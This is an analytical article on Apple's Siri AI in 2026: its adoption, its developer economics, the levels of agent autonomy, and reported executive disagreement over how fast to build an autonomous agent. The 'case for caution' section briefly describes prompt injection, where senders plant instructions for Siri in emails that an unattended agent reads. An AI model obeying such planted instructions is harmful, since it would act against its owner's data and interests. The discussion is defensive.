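In EMARKETER's *Apple's new Siri AI aims to dominate personal assistant market*, analyst Grace Harmon names scale and trust as Apple's two big advantages. The article argues that Siri only needs to be the assistant "already in users' hands", not the smartest one. Many of the people Siri will reach have never opened ChatGPT.

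The growth since 2024 gives this argument some support. People made far more requests of Siri even though reviewers had criticised it for years, which suggests that convenience matters more to them than intelligence. People have to install a new AI assistant app and remember to use it, whereas Siri is already installed and opens when they press a button or say its name.

But people are in the habit of asking Siri for particular things, and Apple has not said what those are. If most requests are for timers, calls and music, the habit may not carry over to parcels and basketball teams. Some owners have also learned over a decade that Siri fails at anything complicated, and they may never discover that it has improved, especially if they haven't turned Siri AI on.

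Many of the 2.5 billion requests also come from people who can't use Siri AI because of their device, language or country. Apple's descriptions of the September release differ. Ternus called it a launch for users of US English, while Rijo found that Apple's material for its television box in October listed English-language Siri AI in eight markets, including the UK and India.

Even a small share of Siri's traffic would matter to developers. If a third of today's requests came from people with Siri AI and one in 100 of those involved an outside app, such apps would receive about 8 million requests a day. Across 10,000 apps, that would average 800 each, which is plenty for a small developer, but a few messaging, music and taxi apps would probably receive most of them. A hiking app might get a handful.

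At one cent each, 8 million requests a day would cost about $30 million a year. Apple could easily afford to support a platform of that size while it waited for people to form new habits.

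## How far Siri should act on its own: Ternus, Federighi and Apple's plans

Today, Siri AI starts working only when asked and stops once it has answered. Apple's next big decision is whether the assistant should keep working after a conversation ends. People inside and outside the company disagree about how soon that should happen.

### Three levels of autonomy

The parcel app's customer could ask Siri for three things that require different amounts of independence.

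| Request | What Siri has to do | When the work ends | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the kettle delivery in my calendar for Friday" | Run one action | When the event is in the calendar | Released in September |
| "Move the kettle to Friday and tell Sam" | Choose several actions and read each result | When Sam has the message | In testing, through the Developer Preview |
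| "Make sure the kettle comes on a day when I'm home" | Follow the delivery and the calendar for days, and act when either changes | When the kettle arrives | Not released |

In *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia*, Montoro (2026) contrasts what Siri can do inside apps now, such as creating a calendar event or taking a photo, with an agent that remembers projects, watches several sources for changes and decides when to go back to unfinished work.

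Siri already acts as an agent when it moves the kettle delivery and then tells Sam. But Apple's executives and the journalists who cover them usually use "agents" to mean software that can manage the delivery all week.

Such software has to choose its own steps and decide when to take them. An automation in Apple's Shortcuts app can start without a request, such as when its owner gets home, but the owner has chosen every step in advance. The planner chooses the steps, but only after someone makes a request. An agent that did both could save its owner much more effort, but it would be harder to supervise because the owner would not know in advance what it would do or when.

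### What Siri would need to keep working

To handle the delivery from Monday to Friday, Siri would have to remember the goal and what it had already tried. The names in the 27.3 beta suggest that the planner holds a skill's instructions only for the current turn, so Apple would need somewhere else to store a task that lasts a week. iClarified, an Apple news site, reported in November that Apple is developing a "Memory Graph" to give Siri personal context. That might help Siri know that the customer works from home on Fridays, but Siri would also need to remember that the courier has already refused Friday.

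Something would also have to prompt Siri to check the delivery again. Hourly checks would add up to 120 over the five days, and because "track delivery" is a custom action, each would need Apple's servers and might count towards the customer's daily limit. It would take less computing for the parcel app to alert the system when the courier changes the day, so that Siri runs the model only then.

Permission is a harder problem because Siri's confirmations work only if the person is there to answer. If the courier moves the delivery at three in the morning, Siri could wake the customer, wait and perhaps miss the courier's deadline, or rely on permission the customer gave on Monday. Permission for "any weekday after five" would let Siri choose Thursday evening, but it is unclear whether that covers paying $8 for an evening slot, unless the customer thought to say so on Monday. If the developer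 requires an unlocked phone for delivery changes, Siri could not make the change while the customer slept, even with permission.

Finally, Siri needs a rule for when to stop. The kettle task ends when the kettle arrives, but "keep my inbox tidy" has no natural end. People would need a list of the tasks Siri was still working on and an easy way to cancel any of them, similar to the view OpenAI has just added for its Dots.

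### Who decides at Apple

John Ternus ran hardware engineering before he became chief executive in September, so his background is in the iPhone and the Mac rather than Siri. MacRumors reported in May that his predecessor, Tim Cook, would become executive chairman.

Craig Federighi runs software at Apple and, according to Rechsteiner (2026) in *Bericht*, has also been responsible for its work on AI since John Giannandrea, the former AI chief, left at the end of 2025. He is therefore responsible for both what Siri can do and the operating systems that limit what it may do with people's data.

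Combining the two jobs makes sense because Federighi takes the blame both if Siri is useless and if it leaks someone's messages. An executive responsible only for making Siri more capable would be tempted to treat every permission screen as an obstacle. But if Federighi is too cautious, there may be nobody below the chief executive with the authority to overrule him.

Federighi called privacy in AI "non-negotiable" at WWDC in June, Rechsteiner reports. That commitment affects how Apple could build an agent, because Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing once it has answered a request. OpenAI can give each Dot a cloud computer that stores its work. To keep its promise, Apple would probably have to store the unfinished task on the customer's device and send the relevant parts to the server each time Siri took a step. If the phone ran out of battery on Wednesday night, work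 on the delivery would stop until someone charged it, unless another of the customer's devices could take over.

Apple could change the design, for example by storing the task online, encrypted so that only the customer's devices can read it. But a server still could not continue the task without one of those devices. Apple may therefore have to either accept a less capable agent or weaken its privacy promise.

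### What Ternus said in public

Analysts asked Ternus about consumer agents such as Meta's Muse when Apple discussed its results on 2 November. He replied that Siri is "primarily request-based today" but that its architecture would let Apple greatly expand what it can do, according to Herrera. He called agentic abilities "promising tools for users" and cautioned that people must be fully aware of the access they grant.

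AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) gave a stronger version of his position, in which Apple wants Siri to offer agentic tools, but only once it can be sure that users truly understand the risks.

The two versions would commit Apple to different things. Apple could make people aware of the access they are granting with a well-designed screen, such as one listing the apps Siri may use for the delivery and what it may do in each. It could hardly ever be sure that they understood the risks. Apple's own engineers describe prompt injection as unsolved, so even an expert could not tell a customer exactly what might go wrong. If AppleInsider's version is right, Apple has set a condition that it could use to postpone an agent indefinitely. Herrera's account is the safer guide because it contains more of Ternus's own words.

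Ternus otherwise sounded content on the call, describing Siri AI as "powerful, personal, and private" and saying that Apple was very pleased with its reviews, according to MacDailyNews's (2026) live notes. Herrera calls the reviews mixed and places the assistant well behind the leading chatbots. In Apple's press release that day, Ternus mentioned Siri AI only after the new phones, home devices and first Mac with touch.

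### What Gurman reported

Six days later, in his newsletter of 8 November, Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist known for reporting Apple's unannounced plans, cited unnamed sources who described a less contented chief executive. According to the passage quoted by Reece (2026), Ternus had met Federighi privately "in recent weeks" and pressed him to speed up the software plans. Ternus wanted Apple to move quickly beyond "merely making necessary improvements to Siri" and was frustrated that the company seemed to treat AI with less urgency than its competitors did.

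Gurman portrays Federighi as an AI sceptic. In Rechsteiner's summary, his concerns include privacy, security and AI's effects on society and jobs. Federighi reportedly plans 12 to 18 months ahead, whereas Apple's hardware teams plan several years ahead. When colleagues disagree with him, he reportedly often keeps arguing until they give up.

Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri's engineering, may also leave that role. Levytam (2026), in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*, writes that he is weighing his future, and Rechsteiner mentions a possible withdrawal. Neither reports that he has decided. The timing would be awkward if he left before spring, when Apple is due to accept the first outside apps with the new connection.

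Gurman's account deserves more trust on whether a meeting took place than on Ternus's frustration or Federighi's scepticism. Several people at Apple would probably know about a meeting. The frustration and scepticism are judgements about what two people think, and Gurman may have heard them from someone with a side in the argument. An employee who wanted faster work on agents, for example, would have a reason to present Federighi as the obstacle.

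Federighi's recent record complicates the description of him as a "sceptic". His organisation released Siri AI in September and opened it to every app in November. Apple can hardly have built the agentic planner, the app skills and the testing tools in the few weeks since the meeting, so work on them must have started before Ternus asked for more speed. Someone can worry about AI's effect on jobs and still build a good assistant. The description would be more informative if Gurman's sources had named a feature that Federighi refused to build.

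### Whether the two accounts conflict

Montoro says the two accounts show a Ternus who is optimistic in public but much more critical in private, and who knows that Apple is still behind. That is a fair description of his tone, since it is hard to be very pleased with the reviews of Siri AI while also regarding the work as necessary improvements that Apple should quickly move beyond.

The accounts of Apple's plans for agents are consistent, though. Ternus publicly set a condition for giving an agent access to people's data, and he reportedly asked Federighi in private to build faster. Apple can develop an agent quickly and still delay its release until it meets that condition. Ternus also had good reason to say little to analysts. If he had promised an agent for 2027, some customers might have waited for it before buying a phone, and Apple would have risked repeating its embarrassment over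 the personalised Siri it promised in 2024.

If the deadline arrived before the safeguards were ready, Ternus would have to delay the agent, release it with fewer abilities, or accept that many people would switch it on without knowing what they had allowed. His public statements don't indicate which he would choose.

### The case for caution

An agent that works unattended can keep using a permission long after its owner has stopped thinking about it. Someone might let Siri read their mail in March so that it can watch for a delivery notice. If they receive 50 messages a day and forget to withdraw the permission, Siri will have read about 4,500 messages by June, and any sender could have tried to plant an instruction for Siri in one of them. When the owner makes a single request instead, Siri reads much less, and the owner is usually there to notice a strange result.

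Apple has so many users that even a rare mistake by Siri would happen often. If 100 million people each gave Siri one long task a day and it did something harmful in one task out of 10,000, it would cause harm 10,000 times a day. A small company with 10,000 customers and the same error rate would have one such case a day and could phone that customer to apologise.

Hardawar (2026), in *I'm Glad Apple Isn't Hyping Up Agentic AI (Yet)*, defended Apple's restraint in Engadget three days after the company announced Siri AI. Hardawar argued that Apple had concentrated on features people could use while its peers were promoting agents. This restraint was sensible at the time given Apple's history, since an assistant that could not reliably find a message should not have been trusted to manage a week's deliveries. The "(Yet)" in the title leaves room for a change of mind.

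The argument is a little weaker now, because it is mainly an objection to hype, and since June OpenAI has begun selling an agent that people can try for themselves. Dots make mistakes, but reviewers have found real uses for them. Apple can no longer dismiss all such agents as marketing, though it can still defend waiting on the ground that its own would not be safe enough.

### The case for speed

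Apple's caution protects its customers only if they wait for Apple's agent. An iPhone owner who wants an agent now can give a Dot their account passwords, and Herrera writes that the new personal agents from Meta and others can shop and check bank statements. iClarified reported in November that Anthropic's Claude can connect to bank accounts. Private Cloud Compute protects none of this data. If Apple could build a safer agent than its rivals, each month of delay would leave some of its customers using a less safe one.

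Apple also has a good foundation for a safer agent, because declared actions limit Siri more tightly than a website login limits a Dot. If Apple waited until all the risks were solved, it would give up this advantage while people got used to something else.

Starting early would also let Apple learn from how people use the assistant. Its testers cannot predict how millions of people will word a goal, or which permissions they will regret granting. Apple could learn this from a limited release, as it is already doing with the Siri AI beta. Gene Munster has warned that personalised agents are the biggest risk to Apple's ecosystem. His warning concerns the company's profits rather than its customers' safety, but it also implies that if Apple releases an agent too late, it might have few customers left to protect.

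These arguments are strongest for different kinds of task, so Apple does not have to accept either side completely. Siri could first follow the delivery for a week and only tell the customer when the day changed. A mistake would then result in an unnecessary notification or a missed one. Later, Siri could prepare the change and ask for approval in the morning. Apple could leave unattended payments until last. An agent that only watches would still need protection against instructions planted in messages from strangers, but if it had no permission to send, delete or buy anything, it would have far fewer ways to carry them out.

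This order would also deal with Ternus's concern about access. People would spend some weeks seeing what Siri noticed and proposed before deciding whether to let it act alone. They would learn more from this than from a permission screen.

### What 2027 might bring

The 2027 date that many headlines gave for an autonomous Siri is Gurman's own estimate. In the Chinese translation of his passage in Ifeng (2026), *苹果AI计划曝光*, Gurman says he has been told that Apple eventually wants Siri to go in the direction of Dots, Muse and Grok, which can keep working towards a goal without an instruction for every step. He then says he believes Siri could become more like an agent as early as next year. Chawake (2026), in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, merges what Gurman was told with his estimate, writing that Apple "could deliver an agentic Siri as early as next year".

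AppleInsider gave spring 2027 as the date for Siri's greater control of apps, which is also when the App Store will start accepting apps that use the new connection. Those apps will let Siri do more when someone asks, but they don't require it to act unasked, so their arrival would not mean that Apple had released an autonomous Siri.

Apple normally announces its next systems in June and releases them in September, so an agent would most likely arrive in iOS 28 if Gurman is right about the year. Rechsteiner notes that the same newsletter described a new development rhythm for iOS 28, and iClarified reported that engineers would get more time to build new features. The extra time could help Federighi's teams attempt something as large as an agent. Still, planning an agent is far from releasing one, as Apple's reported plan to allow several chatbots in Siri has shown.

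Reece, a software developer and blogger, thinks Apple has not yet caught up but expects its agreement with Google to help it leap forward next year as Gemini improves. Better models would make fewer mistakes over a long task, but Apple would still have to decide where to store the unfinished work and what Siri may do while the user is asleep.

On 20 November, Pandey (2026) reported in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* that new Apple job listings pointed to a personal agent that could complete complex tasks and compete with Muse and Dots. Because the listings come from Apple itself, they support Gurman's account of the direction better than another anonymous source would. They are weaker evidence for the release date. An engineer who joined in January would have about five months before Apple's usual June announcement and eight before the September release, so existing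 staff will have built most of any agent Apple releases in 2027.
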